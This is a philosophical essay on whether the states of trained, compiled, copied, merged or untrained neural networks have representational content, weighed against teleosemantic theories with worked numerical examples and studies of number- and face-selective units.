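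Take a single unit that is supposed to respond to red. It has one weight, which is 0.5, and its input is a number for how red a patch is. For a certain red patch the input is 0.7, and the target, which is the output the trainer wants, is 1. One training step goes like this:

1. The unit multiplies 0.7 by 0.5 and gets 0.35. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It turns 0.35 into an output of 0.587.
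2. The loss measures how far the output is from the target. When the target is 1, a common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the output. Here that is 0.53, and it would be 0 if the output were 1.
3. The slope of the loss tells the trainer how the loss would change if the weight grew. For this kind of loss, the slope is the output minus the target, times the input: (0.587 − 1) × 0.7 = −0.289. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller loss.
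4. The trainer multiplies the slope by a step size, here 1, and subtracts the result from the weight. The weight moves from 0.5 to 0.789.

If the same patch appears again, the output is 0.635 and the loss is 0.45. A useful detector must also give a low output when nothing red is there. This unit can't yet, because an input of 0 gives an output of 0.5 whatever the weight is. It would need a second adjustable number and some examples with a target of 0. Real training repeats the step for many weights and examples.

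The weight is 0.789 rather than 0.5 because responding more strongly to red lowers the loss. Selection explains why animals have hearts in a similar way, but hearts pumped blood before selection favoured them, whereas the unit's weight rose before the unit had ever given the stronger response. The trainer raised it by calculating what a larger weight *would* do. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe the mathematics as making small changes and checking whether they would have improved the score. So after one step, the stronger response has not yet succeeded at anything. As training continues, the unit responds to each new red patch using its current weight, and if a strong response to red raised the loss, the next step would weaken it. After a long run, the weight has its value partly because of what the unit actually did.

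### Selection without a population

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, much as traits that improve fitness do, and the function of a pattern of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. The one crucial difference they see is that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards a lower loss. They don't think this matters, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This seems right. If mutations had been biased towards better hearts, we would still have hearts because they pump blood.

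The lack of a population is harder to dismiss. When good eyes spread through a species, animals with worse eyes leave fewer offspring, and no individual animal has to change. In training there is only one network, and the trainer changes it by overwriting the old weight of 0.5. Even if each version of the network counts as the offspring of the version before, every version has exactly one offspring, however well it performs. If functions require traits to spread by reproduction, the unit has no function.

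The result is less clear on Garson's definition, which also counts a trait that lasts longer than its competitors. Suppose our unit had several inputs, and the other weights had already raised its output for the red patch to 0.95. The slope for our weight would be (0.95 − 1) × 0.7 = −0.035, so the weight would grow by only 0.035. When one weight reduces the error, the others change less. Many trainers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so only weights that keep lowering the loss stay large. Together, these effects come close to competition. But the weight in the original example has no competitors, so it has no function on this definition, although the same weight in a larger network might have one.

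Shea's definition fits training best, because it requires only that feedback about good effects stabilised a response. Cutter and Tye's wording may fit too, since they allow optimal conditions to come from a process in an individual's development that is analogous to natural selection.

To see whether reproduction should matter, imagine a trainer who makes a hundred copies of the unit with random weights. The trainer deletes the half with the highest loss, copies the rest with small random changes, and repeats this many times. One of the resulting units could have exactly the weight that gradient descent finds. That unit would have a function even on the strictest definition, while the identical unit trained by gradient descent would not. Historical theorists can accept that two identical units differ, since they already say this of Davidson and Swampman. But they should be able to explain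 why this particular difference in the units' histories affects what they represent. Theorists introduced functions into the theory of content to provide a standard that a state could fail to meet. Feedback provides such a standard whether or not anything reproduces, so it is hard to see why content should need reproduction.

For Dretske, training may provide the wrong kind of function. He held that experiences need systemic functions, which come from evolution, and that functions acquired through an individual's learning produce only thoughts. If training is a kind of individual learning, a network could have something like a belief that a patch is red without any state like the experience of red. Early and later training use the same procedure on the same weights, so dividing them into evolution and learning would be much less sharp than the division between a species' evolution and its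 members' learning. Still, one might compare early training to evolution because it builds the network's detectors from nothing, as evolution built our eyes, and count only later training as learning.

### What would the function be?

Even if training gives a system functions, we still need to know which ones. Cappelen and Dever imagine a program called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores human assessors had given. With different training data, the same initial program might have learned to estimate people's political affiliation. Nothing in the initial program makes 550 a credit score, so it is natural to look to the training for what does. Later in their book, Cappelen and Dever propose that function helps to explain how an AI system's output can apply a description to someone.

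However, the loss in this story measures only agreement with the assessors. If they were prejudiced against one part of town, a network that shared their prejudice would have had a lower loss than one that judged applicants fairly. So one could say that the score's function is to match what an assessor would have said, not to indicate whether Lucie will repay the loan.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise the same problem more sharply. In the first and longest stage of training, called pre-training, the model receives part of a text and predicts the next word. If the text reads "On a clear day the sky is blue", training makes "blue" more probable after the first seven words. If the text had said "green", training would have made "green" more probable, whatever colour the sky was, because the loss compares the model's prediction only with the next word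 in the text.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, concludes that pre-training doesn't give a model the kind of function that mental content requires, which has to involve the world. Patrick Butlin argued for a similar conclusion in 2021, though he has since modified his view. Grindrod imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would probably predict the next word very well, but there would be nothing for its states to represent. (Grindrod still thinks that a model's *words* can have meaning, because they belong to a language that people already use.)

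The example shows that skill at prediction is not enough for content, but not that a model trained on English lacks content. On a historical theory, content depends on what actually explained the successful prediction, and the world might be part of that explanation in the English model's case but not in the example.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training on words could favour states that track the world, as a means of predicting those words. Representing some physics, for example, would help a network predict the words in a physics textbook. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe this in terms of a *proximate* function, predicting the next word, and *ultimate* functions that the prediction serves. They also argue that, because there are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, a network that keeps track of the situation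 and works out what people would write about it needs far less capacity than one that memorises every sentence.

Both papers discuss an experiment with Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers trained a second program, a probe, to work out from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the internal activity to match a different board, the network's predictions changed to fit that board, so the network was using the information about the board that it carried.

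This is good evidence that training on sequences can produce states that track what lies behind the sequences. But Othello is a special case. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that its rules are a bit like a grammar, in that they allow some moves and forbid others. A list of moves also determines the position on the board, so one could say the network tracks a complicated feature of the list. By contrast, the sentence "the sky is blue" doesn't determine the colour of the sky. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pre-training gives worldly functions in limited domains.

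Tye's definition makes the problem harder by requiring that a state occur *because of* what it represents. This requirement supported reading the frog's state as representing small dark moving things rather than food. When someone types a sentence about the sky, the immediate cause of the model's state is the sentence. Someone who thinks the state represents the sky can reply that the sky caused someone to write about it, and that we rely on similar chains ourselves. As Grindrod notes, our only links to Aristotle run through historical texts and testimony. The Aristotle example shows that a long causal chain can support content, but not that the content must come from the far end of the chain.

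### Fine-tuning on human judgements

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after pre-training to improve its answers. In one method, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who always prefer the truer answer. If the question is what colour ripe tomatoes are, success now depends on tomatoes and not only on the words people tend to use. States that carry information about tomatoes help the model succeed, so training retains them. These states still have the function of carrying that information even if the model sometimes makes mistakes.

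Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor procedure should make the difference between having content and lacking it. Most of what makes these models impressive comes from pre-training, and their performance led people to ask whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and content are separate, since very simple organisms can have states with content and a complex system may lack them. Any historical theorist has to agree, because historical theories deny content to Swampman even though he performs perfectly well.

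They accept that two models with exactly the same weights can have states that differ in content. Suppose one model goes through pre-training and fine-tuning, while another goes through pre-training alone and, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with the same weights. The two models will respond identically to every question, but any state that owes its content to fine-tuning in the first model has no such content in the second. No test of how the models now work could reveal the difference, so it is hard to see what this content explains about their behaviour.

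Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which link between a state and the world matters, but holds that the problem of how a language model's states could have it remains unsolved. One reason to doubt that fine-tuning provides this link is that it tests the model's answers only against judges' verdicts, and real judges reward what they *believe* to be true. If most of them believed that the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, training would favour saying so. Fine-tuning might therefore give the model's states the function of tracking human opinion.

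One worry is that the content belongs to the judges and not to the model, but dog breeding suggests otherwise. Breeders selected pointers for how well they pointed at game birds, yet the behaviour now belongs to the dogs and doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it. A more serious worry is that the judges' opinions match the truth in most of the training, so the history fits either function, tracking opinion or tracking truth. One can reply that judges' opinions about tomatoes are useful to the model only because the judges have seen tomatoes, but the same training would have rewarded a shared illusion just as much.

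Human judgement also seems to be involved in much simpler machines. In 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their argument in a blog post, and a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, replied with the example of a PID controller, a common device that can, for instance, keep a furnace at a set temperature. Engineers tune the controller until it does this well. If success under human supervision is enough for content, the controller's states seem to qualify. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they insist that having content doesn't require understanding or consciousness. A representationalist would then have another reason to require much more than content for experience.

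Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that training produces the right sort of state at all. Training clearly produces what Wu calls statistical encodings, which compress the patterns in the training data. But a full representation must also guide the system in a way that depends on what it is about, and the system's own organisation, not just an observer's judgement, must make error possible. Wu argues that theories based on selection take such organisation for granted without explaining how it first arises. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but the first animals need one as much as networks do. Wu presents this as a problem for all the leading theories of representation, so it gives no reason to prefer evolution to training.

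*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a conference abstract from June 2026, accepts that training can provide functions but denies that they are the useful ones. Its example is a chatbot that a company trains to predict words and then uses to answer factual questions. Researchers who study the chatbot's inner workings usually want to know how those workings contribute to the answers, so the abstract ties content to what people now use the system for. This fits the researchers' practical aims, but what a scientist finds useful to explain can't by itself settle what a state represents.

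### Training data as the ancestral environment

Tye's theory can avoid some of this dispute because it uses selection only to pick out the optimal conditions and doesn't need each state to have a function of its own. For a trained network, the natural proposal is that conditions are optimal when the network works as it did in training and receives the same kind of input. The training data then correspond to the environment in which our ancestors evolved. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions this idea in passing when it describes theories on which a state represents what it correlates with under relevant conditions, "possibly evolutionary or training conditions".

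Suppose a camera sends a network three numbers between 0 and 1, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. One unit fires when the red number exceeds the blue number by more than 0.2. The trainer used pictures of red, blue and grey things in daylight, with a target of 1 for the red things and 0 for the others. The table shows how the unit responds to several things, first with the camera working normally and then with its red and blue channels swapped.

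| Thing in view | Red light | Blue light | Difference with good camera | Difference after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomato | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 (fires) | −0.7 (silent) |
| Blue cup | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 (silent) | 0.7 (fires) |
| White wall in daylight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (silent) | 0 (silent) |
| White wall under red lamp | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 (fires) | −0.7 (silent) |
| Lemon | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 (fires) | −0.8 (silent) |

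In the training conditions, the unit fires if and only if something red is in view, and it fires because that thing is red. So by Tye's definition it represents red. A white wall under a red lamp also makes it fire, but the training pictures included no red lamps, so that firing is an error. The proposal gives the result we wanted without mentioning what the unit means.

The lemon is more difficult. It makes the unit fire in ordinary daylight, and the only unusual thing about it is that the trainer never used a yellow object. If optimal conditions include only the kinds of object in the training pictures, the unit represents red and misrepresents the lemon. If they include any object in daylight, the unit doesn't track red even in optimal conditions. It tracks something like reflecting clearly more red light than blue, which tomatoes, oranges and lemons all do. English has no ordinary colour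 word for exactly that range. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that networks have "alien" contents like this, which don't match human concepts.

Being new is not enough to make the lemon's conditions suboptimal, since on Tye's account human vision can represent a shade that no ancestor ever saw. Conditions can also be in the training data without being optimal. If the trainer had included a few pictures of white walls under red lamps, with a target of 0, the unit would have fired at them and raised the loss, but if they were rare enough, training might have left the unit much as it was. We should instead count conditions as optimal only if the unit's responses in them helped to lower the loss. This is like counting only the ancestral conditions in which eyes helped animals to survive, and it still uses only targets and outputs. It doesn't settle the case of the lemon,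 since the unit had neither succeeded nor failed with anything yellow.

### A camera with its channels swapped

Now suppose a technician accidentally swaps the red and blue channels while repairing the camera. Training has finished, so the weights stay the same. The blue cup now makes the unit fire, and the tomato doesn't.

On a historical account, the unit still represents red, because that is what it tracked in the training conditions. It misrepresents the cup as red and fails to detect the tomato. On an account that looks only at a state's present causes, the unit now represents blue and is right about the cup. The camera is much like the traveller on Inverted Earth, except that it can't tell us that everything looks as it did before, so we have to decide what the unit represents without any report of experience.

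The unit's response can't count as an error on a theory based on information alone. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Use and usability* with the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person reaches left for something on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But their visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's. In the same way, the unit's firing is as good a sign of blue things after the swap as it was of red things before.

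Suppose the unit's signal controls a robot arm that picks tomatoes. After the swap, the arm picks up the blue cup and leaves the tomatoes on the plant. A historical theorist can say that the arm responds properly to a false signal. A theorist who looks only at present causes can say that the signal is true but the arm responds to it in the wrong way. Both descriptions fit the failure, but the historical one fits the repair better, because the fault is in the camera's wiring and the arm has not changed.

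But we can reach the same verdict without appealing to the past. The arm is *now* set up to treat the unit's firing as a sign of something worth picking, and it needs to pick tomatoes. A present-tense account that includes how a system uses its states, and not just what causes them, could therefore imply that the unit still represents red. The example is a stronger objection to basing content on present causes alone than to present-tense accounts in general.

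The historical verdict also depends on an assumption about what the unit represented. During training, red things always came with a high number in the camera's first channel. If the unit's job was to signal that the first number was well above the third, then it still does so after the swap and makes no mistake about the cup. The historical theorist needs to show that the unit's success in training depended on red things and not just on the numbers. The targets offer some support, because the trainer assigned them by looking at the objects, but each target was attached to a picture that was only a list of numbers.

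### Training after the swap

Suppose the trainer notices the problem and resumes training the unit to fire at red things, with the camera still wired wrongly. We can give the unit an adjustable weight, starting at 1, so that it fires when the weight times the difference between the first and third numbers is greater than 0.2. As before, training uses a smooth version of the rule, in which the unit subtracts 0.2 from this product and applies the logistic function, and an output above 0.5 counts as firing.

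The trainer shows the tomato and the cup in turn, with a step size of 1. The weight falls from 1 to 0.50 after the tomato, and to 0.13 after the cup. At that weight the unit can't fire at anything, because the difference between two of the camera's numbers is never more than 1. After another tomato the weight is −0.27, and after another cup it is −0.56. The tomato now gives −0.56 × −0.7 = 0.39, and the unit fires at it but not at the cup.

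If present causes fix content, the unit represented red before the swap, blue after it, then briefly nothing, and finally red again. On a historical account, the unit can have represented red throughout, and training repaired it. This seems a better description of what the trainer did.

In a larger network, the loss could fall in another way. Later units, which receive our unit's signal, might change first and use its firing as a sign of *blue*. The network would then name colours correctly even though our unit still fired at blue things. Further training would keep the unit firing at blue things, because the loss would rise if it drifted back towards red. Training originally produced the unit's weight because of success with red things, but would now preserve it because of success with blue ones.

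A defender of a historical account then has to decide which part of the past counts. If only the original training does, the unit misrepresents every blue thing as red for as long as the network lasts, even though the rest of the network uses it successfully. If later training counts too, the unit comes to represent blue. Coelho Mollo and Millière's view favours the second answer, since they hold that even brief learning begins to establish new functions. For a while it may then be indeterminate which colour the unit represents, as it was for the traveller halfway through her stay, but in the network's case we don't also have to explain how the colour looks.

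The traveller's evolutionary history stays the same after the move to Inverted Earth, but each further step of training adds to the history that is supposed to determine a network's content. That history is settled only while the network's weights stay the same. If later learning can change what a network's states represent, a theorist who accepts training as a source of content must explain why fifty years of learning behind inverting lenses wouldn't also change what the traveller's states represent.

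## What of machines that were designed, copied or never trained?

A network's training history might fix what its states represent, but some networks have no such history of their own. An engineer can write a network's weights by hand, copy them from another network or set them at random. Unlike Swampman, these networks exist, so a theorist can't dismiss them as imaginary.

### A network compiled from a program

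Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models. The compiler involves no training. In their main example, the program reads a string of letters and works out, at each letter, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given the string x, a, c, x, the compiled network takes two steps:

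1. One layer sets a number called is_x to 1 at every "x" and to 0 at every other letter. This gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. The next layer averages these numbers from the start of the string up to each letter. This gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The network keeps 14 numbers for each letter. Twelve of them encode the input, and the other two are is_x and the running fraction. When the network works as its programmers intended, is_x is 1 if and only if, and because, the letter is "x". If working as intended counts as optimal conditions, then by Tye's definition is_x represents that the letter is "x".

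The standard here comes from a **derived function**, which is a function that a designer or user gives a thing. Suppose a memory fault alters one weight, so that is_x is also 1 at every "a". The program specifies 0 there, so is_x is wrong. The network can therefore be wrong without any ancestors or training.

A derived function can still be unclear. Suppose the programmer wanted to count the letter "y" but typed "x" by mistake. Then is_x is right at every "x" if we judge it by the program, but wrong at every "x" and every "y" if we judge it by what the programmer wanted. We would normally blame the program and not the network, but assigning blame doesn't determine what the number represents. The weights don't determine this either, because the labels Tracr gives its numbers at an intermediate stage are absent from the finished network.

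### Does the content belong to the machine?

Dretske would call the content of is_x conventional, like a speedometer's, rather than natural, like an experience's. He points out that we can change or even remove conventional content by changing how we use or regard the thing that has it. For example, we could all agree to use the words "bright orange pumpkin" for something else.

There is a good reason for this distinction, since a maker's intention is itself a state whose content needs explaining. But a manufactured thing may still have content of its own, because content can come from someone's purposes without continuing to depend on them. A word's meaning comes from people's purposes and continues to depend on them. It is doubtful that is_x still depends on anyone's purposes for its content, since the next layer will go on averaging the numbers whatever anyone thinks about them.

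Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that our own purposes are derived too. He imagined someone who wants to spend centuries in hibernation and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot's goals come from its builder, but it has to pursue them alone in circumstances the builder never foresaw. Dennett thought that our relation to our genes is much like the robot's relation to its builder, because our genes "built" us to preserve them. Dretske can fairly answer that genes have no intentions, so our functions do not come from anyone who already has purposes. This answer shows that the robot and the human differ in origin, but it does not explain why the robot's states should be any less its own because their functions came from somebody's mind.

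Suppose biologists discovered that alien engineers had designed the first human eyes. If derived functions can't support experience, the first people with those eyes had no visual experience, even if they used them to get around well. Their descendants might have it, because natural selection would since have kept the eyes for what they do. Someone who already accepts that Swampman feels nothing may accept this too, but anyone else has a reason to doubt that the difference between natural and derived functions matters so much.

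*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction. It says that for a system to have states about something is for it to have a finite structure that produces correct and independent outputs over some domain, whether in silicon or in living tissue. The letter-counting network meets this definition. But the definition applies only where we can specify which outputs are correct, and we could not agree on that for the mistyped program. It therefore needs the kind of standard that functions were supposed to provide.

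*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a network that steers a real tractor and whose weights came from a language model rather than from training. If one of the network's states falsely signals that the tractor has drifted to the left, the tractor turns right and leaves its row, whether or not anyone is watching the signal. The machine itself uses the state, so in that sense the content belongs to the machine. But leaving the row is a failure only because the farmer wants straight rows, whereas a frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry regardless of what anyone wants from it.

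Derived function therefore seems to be enough for a state to be right or wrong, which is all that Tye's definition needs from optimal conditions. Dretske, however, requires natural functions for experience.

### A designer that is not a person

The idea of a designer's purpose is more complicated when the designer is a machine. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the experiment and examined the original network GPT-6 Astra wrote for Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two of its units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land.

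The people who asked for the network wanted it to play Breakout, but none of them intended any particular unit to track the ball. If Astra has purposes, the units have derived functions in the usual way. If it has none, we can still say that each unit's derived function is its contribution to what the people wanted, since a part can get a derived function even if nobody thought about that part.

The original purpose also explains which conditions are optimal. Goworek and colleagues made a version of Breakout with left and right swapped. A network written for the standard game scored 0.5 on it, while networks written for the swapped game averaged 515. The first network scored badly because it was outside the conditions Astra had written it for, not because it was broken.

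A little training may not turn these derived functions into selected ones, because it may replace the design instead of confirming it. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, one standard training update removed most of the success of a written network, which it describes as a program in network form.

### What copying passes on

When a company trains a network and installs copies of it on a thousand computers, the copies have not been trained themselves. They share the original's functions only if functions can pass from one network to another.

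Millikan's account suggests that they can. As Grindrod explains, she holds that the function of a linguistic device, such as a word, depends on its reproductive history, whatever it does on a particular occasion. Roughly, one thing reproduces another if they share a feature and the copy would have differed in that feature if the original had. Copied weights meet this condition. If training had given our single red-detecting unit a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.789, its copy would have had a weight of 0.6.

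Copying also adds reproduction, which training lacks. People make many copies of networks that work well and delete the others, so some networks have more "offspring" than others because of what they do. A theorist who thinks functions require reproduction might have to say that the copies have functions and the original has none, just as Peters's mutant lacks the content that its offspring have. This odd result doesn't arise if feedback during training can also give a network functions, because the original then has functions to pass on.

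We also need to know what has the function. Goldstein and Levinstein assign it to a configuration of weights. Cappelen and Dever distinguish an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure from the physical thing that implements it. An abstract structure has no location or origin, so it has no history. If the function belonged to the abstract structure, any network with the same weights would share it, including one that arose by chance. A historical theorist should therefore assign the function to physical networks and say that copying passes it on.

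Wu points out that teleosemantics requires a suitable use downstream as well as a history of selection. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes a method of building a trained network's calculations into extra layers of a second model, which then receives the results as ordinary pieces of text. The copied calculations depend on the originals, so they seem to inherit their functions, much as silicon chips might take over the functions of neurons. But if the second model did not use the results, the transplanted states would lack the use that teleosemantics requires, despite their history.

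### Compressed and merged weights

Compression makes a less faithful copy. If an engineer rounds the red detector's weight from 0.789 to 0.8, its output for the patch used in training changes only from 0.635 to 0.636. A weight of 0.76 would also have been rounded to 0.8, so the copy doesn't preserve the exact original weight. Children also differ from their parents, but we still think their hearts have functions.

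Lindner and colleagues compress their compiled networks more drastically, by training a single matrix that maps the network's internal numbers into fewer dimensions. All the other weights stay unchanged. The loss measures how far the compressed network departs from the original, both in its final output and at each layer. Compression drops unnecessary features and makes less important ones share dimensions. A dropped feature leaves no state to inherit its function, but when two features share dimensions, a combination of numbers may inherit a function that a single number used to have.

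This training also rewards matching the original, even where the original is wrong. If the original counts "x" where the programmer wanted "y", a compressed network that corrected the mistake would have a higher loss. The compressed network therefore has the same mismatch between what the program does and what the programmer intended, and its training adds a reason to interpret it by what the program does.

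Merging is harder to classify. In the simplest kind, an engineer averages the weights of two networks. Suppose both networks contain the camera unit with an adjustable weight. In one network the weight is 1 and the unit detects red things, while in the other it is −1 and the unit detects blue things. The average is 0, so the merged unit never fires. If the unit is malfunctioning, like a malformed heart that fails to pump, we have as much reason to say that it is meant to detect blue as that it is meant to detect red.

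The order of the units causes a further problem. *Weight Space Representation* (2026) notes that reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks may therefore do the same job with their units in different orders, and averaging them position by position would combine units that never did the same thing. The merged network may still work well, but its parents' functions don't settle what its states represent.

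Some networks derive from far more than two earlier ones. A 2026 paper, *Position*, proposes using the millions of existing trained networks as data for generating new weights, and argues that such weights often perform as well as fine-tuned ones. A generated network need not copy any particular ancestor. If people keep it because it works, its own record is a better reason to assign it functions than its ancestry is.

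### A match by luck

Swampman's counterpart is a network that matches a trained one by chance. If a network has 100 weights, each stored in 8 bits, each weight can have any of 256 values. A computer that sets each weight at random, with every value equally likely, has a probability of (1/256)¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴¹, of matching a given network. At a billion networks a second since the Big Bang, it would have tried only about 4 × 10²⁶.

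The odds improve a little if we require only a network that computes the same thing. If the hundred weights belong to ten hidden units with ten weights each, we can arrange the units in 3,628,800 orders without changing the result. This raises the probability to about 5 × 10⁻²³⁵.

A copy of a network and a network that matched it by chance would be identical bit for bit, but on a historical account only the copy would inherit any content. Nobody will ever have to apply this verdict to a network of a hundred weights, because if two files have the same hundred weights, you can be sure that one is a copy of the other or that both have a common source. Papineau could therefore set the chance match aside, as he does Swampman.

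But the odds depend on size. A unit with a single random 8-bit weight has one chance in 256 of exactly matching a given trained unit, so about ten out of 2,560 such units would match it. Papineau can't dismiss such small duplicates as rare, but he can answer that nothing so simple fills the role of a belief. Tye's definition, however, applies to single states, so he has to say whether a state that tracks something by accident has content.

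### Number detectors without training

Researchers have looked for such states in AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained AlexNet. They then showed it three sets of images containing 1 to 30 dots, designed to separate number from other visual features. Some units responded selectively to particular numbers. Shuffling destroys the arrangement that training produced but keeps the values of the weights, so the network still retained something from its training.

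In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and the same colleagues published a fuller study of number-selective units in untrained networks. KAIST, the South Korean university where they worked, attributes the result to the statistical complexity of the network's layered wiring. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also found number-selective units in an untrained network, including some that responded most to an empty display. The untrained network's number-selective units varied more in their responses than those in a trained network, and too many of them preferred the smallest or largest numbers.

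Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that these units respond to number at all. They used a standard test that counts a unit as number-selective if its response differs significantly between numbers but not between the three sets of images. With 336 images, 12.8 per cent of the 37,632 units in an untrained network's final convolutional layer passed. The figure for a network trained to recognise objects had been 9.6 per cent. The share fell sharply in both networks as Zhang and Wu added images, and in the trained network it reached zero at 80 images for each combination of number and image set.

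Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 12.8 per cent. The test's threshold for number was 1 per cent, so chance should produce fewer than 400 such units, but about 4,800 passed. More likely, the units respond to features that go with number, such as the size or spacing of the dots. A larger test reveals this dependence, which a small one can miss. If this explanation is right, the number itself doesn't cause the units' responses, so they don't track number in Tye's sense.

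Training for number made a difference that held up in a larger test. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to name the number of objects, 68.4 per cent of its units passed the smaller test and about 60 per cent passed the larger one. But the network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 per cent when the objects varied more in size than they had in training.

A theorist who asks only what each unit in a network represents may also miss the state that tracks number. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, tested trained networks on 16,000 images of everyday objects. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the final layer's units were number-selective, even in networks that had learned to judge number fairly well. Brandes and colleagues suggest that a pattern across many units carries the information.

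### Face detectors without training

The evidence about faces is stronger. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave 100 AlexNet networks random weights and showed them faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of other object, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (0.58 per cent) responded significantly more to faces. Chance would produce about 43 at most at the threshold they used.

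The units responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, and less to images that kept the texture of a face without its overall shape. They also responded to four new sets of faces that had not been used to find them. Such units appeared across a wide range of random starting weights. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for 39 of 1,000 other classes of object, including a flower called the gazania.

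This is good evidence that a state can respond to faces without having been selected to do so. It doesn't establish Tye's "if and only if", because units that respond more strongly to faces on average may still respond strongly to some other things. Baek and colleagues used a search procedure to generate images that excited the face units as much as possible. The images were roughly face-like and excited the units more than the photographs of faces did. We can call those responses errors only if we know which conditions are optimal.

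We also need to know whether anything uses the units. Baker and colleagues separate a state that carries information from one that carries it in a usable form, and both from one that a system actually uses. In the untrained network, nothing used the face units to detect faces. Baek and colleagues then trained a separate classifier to sort images into faces and other things on the basis of the network's responses. With 465 face units, the classifier did almost as well as with all 43,264 units, so the information was in a usable form. The accounts of optimal conditions give different verdicts before and after someone adds the classifier:

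| What makes conditions optimal | Before the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| They are usual | Roughly faces, if the usual input is ordinary photographs | The same |
| They help the system flourish, survive or maintain itself | No content, since nothing is good or bad for the network | The same |
| The unit contributes to an ability in them | No content, since the unit contributes to no relevant ability | Faces, since the unit helps to detect them |
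| The unit's selected function, if this requires reproduction | No content | No content |
| Feedback about success | No content | Possibly faces |
| A designer's or user's purpose | No content about faces | Faces, since the researchers use the unit to detect them |

Fodor's theory doesn't clearly settle this case. Faces and face-like images both excite the unit through their shape, so it is hard to show that the unit's connection to one depends on its connection to the other.

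The entry for feedback is uncertain because training shaped the classifier but left the face unit unchanged. An unchanged thing can still acquire a use, as a tree's shadow does when a villager learns to tell the time from it. On Shea's account, the classifier's success could give the unit content, because the unit's correlation with faces explains that success. The unit would then resemble Swampman's state R after his first few meals.

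### How much of the design is in the architecture?

Someone could object that an untrained AlexNet isn't an accident, because engineers chose its layers and connections and only the weights are random. *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled by untrained convolutional networks*, a 2020 paper that compares such networks with the human visual system, makes the general point that a network's responses depend on its architecture as well as its training.

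Baek and colleagues provide some evidence of this. Face units were rare in the first two layers, at 0.008 and 0.047 per cent, but reached about half a per cent in the next three, so stacking layers matters. AlexNet also applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which suits a world where an object looks much the same wherever it is. People chose and kept this design because networks built this way learn to recognise objects.

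The architecture therefore has a function, which is to learn, but that function belongs to the whole network. Nobody chose the layers so that an untrained unit would respond to faces or gazanias. Those responses are a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat, so on Dretske's theory the face unit has no content.

Tye's theory is less clear, because it requires only that the *system* work as designed. If an untrained AlexNet is working as designed when it receives ordinary photographs, a unit that tracked faces in those conditions would represent faces, though nobody selected or intended it for that purpose.

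But AlexNet's designers meant it to be trained. If its optimal conditions are those after training, what the face unit would track depends on which training the network receives. Baek and colleagues trained copies of the network on different collections of images. Face units became more selective when the collection included an added set of faces. They became less selective when it had no recognisable faces, and also when it was the standard collection, which contains faces but has no category for them.
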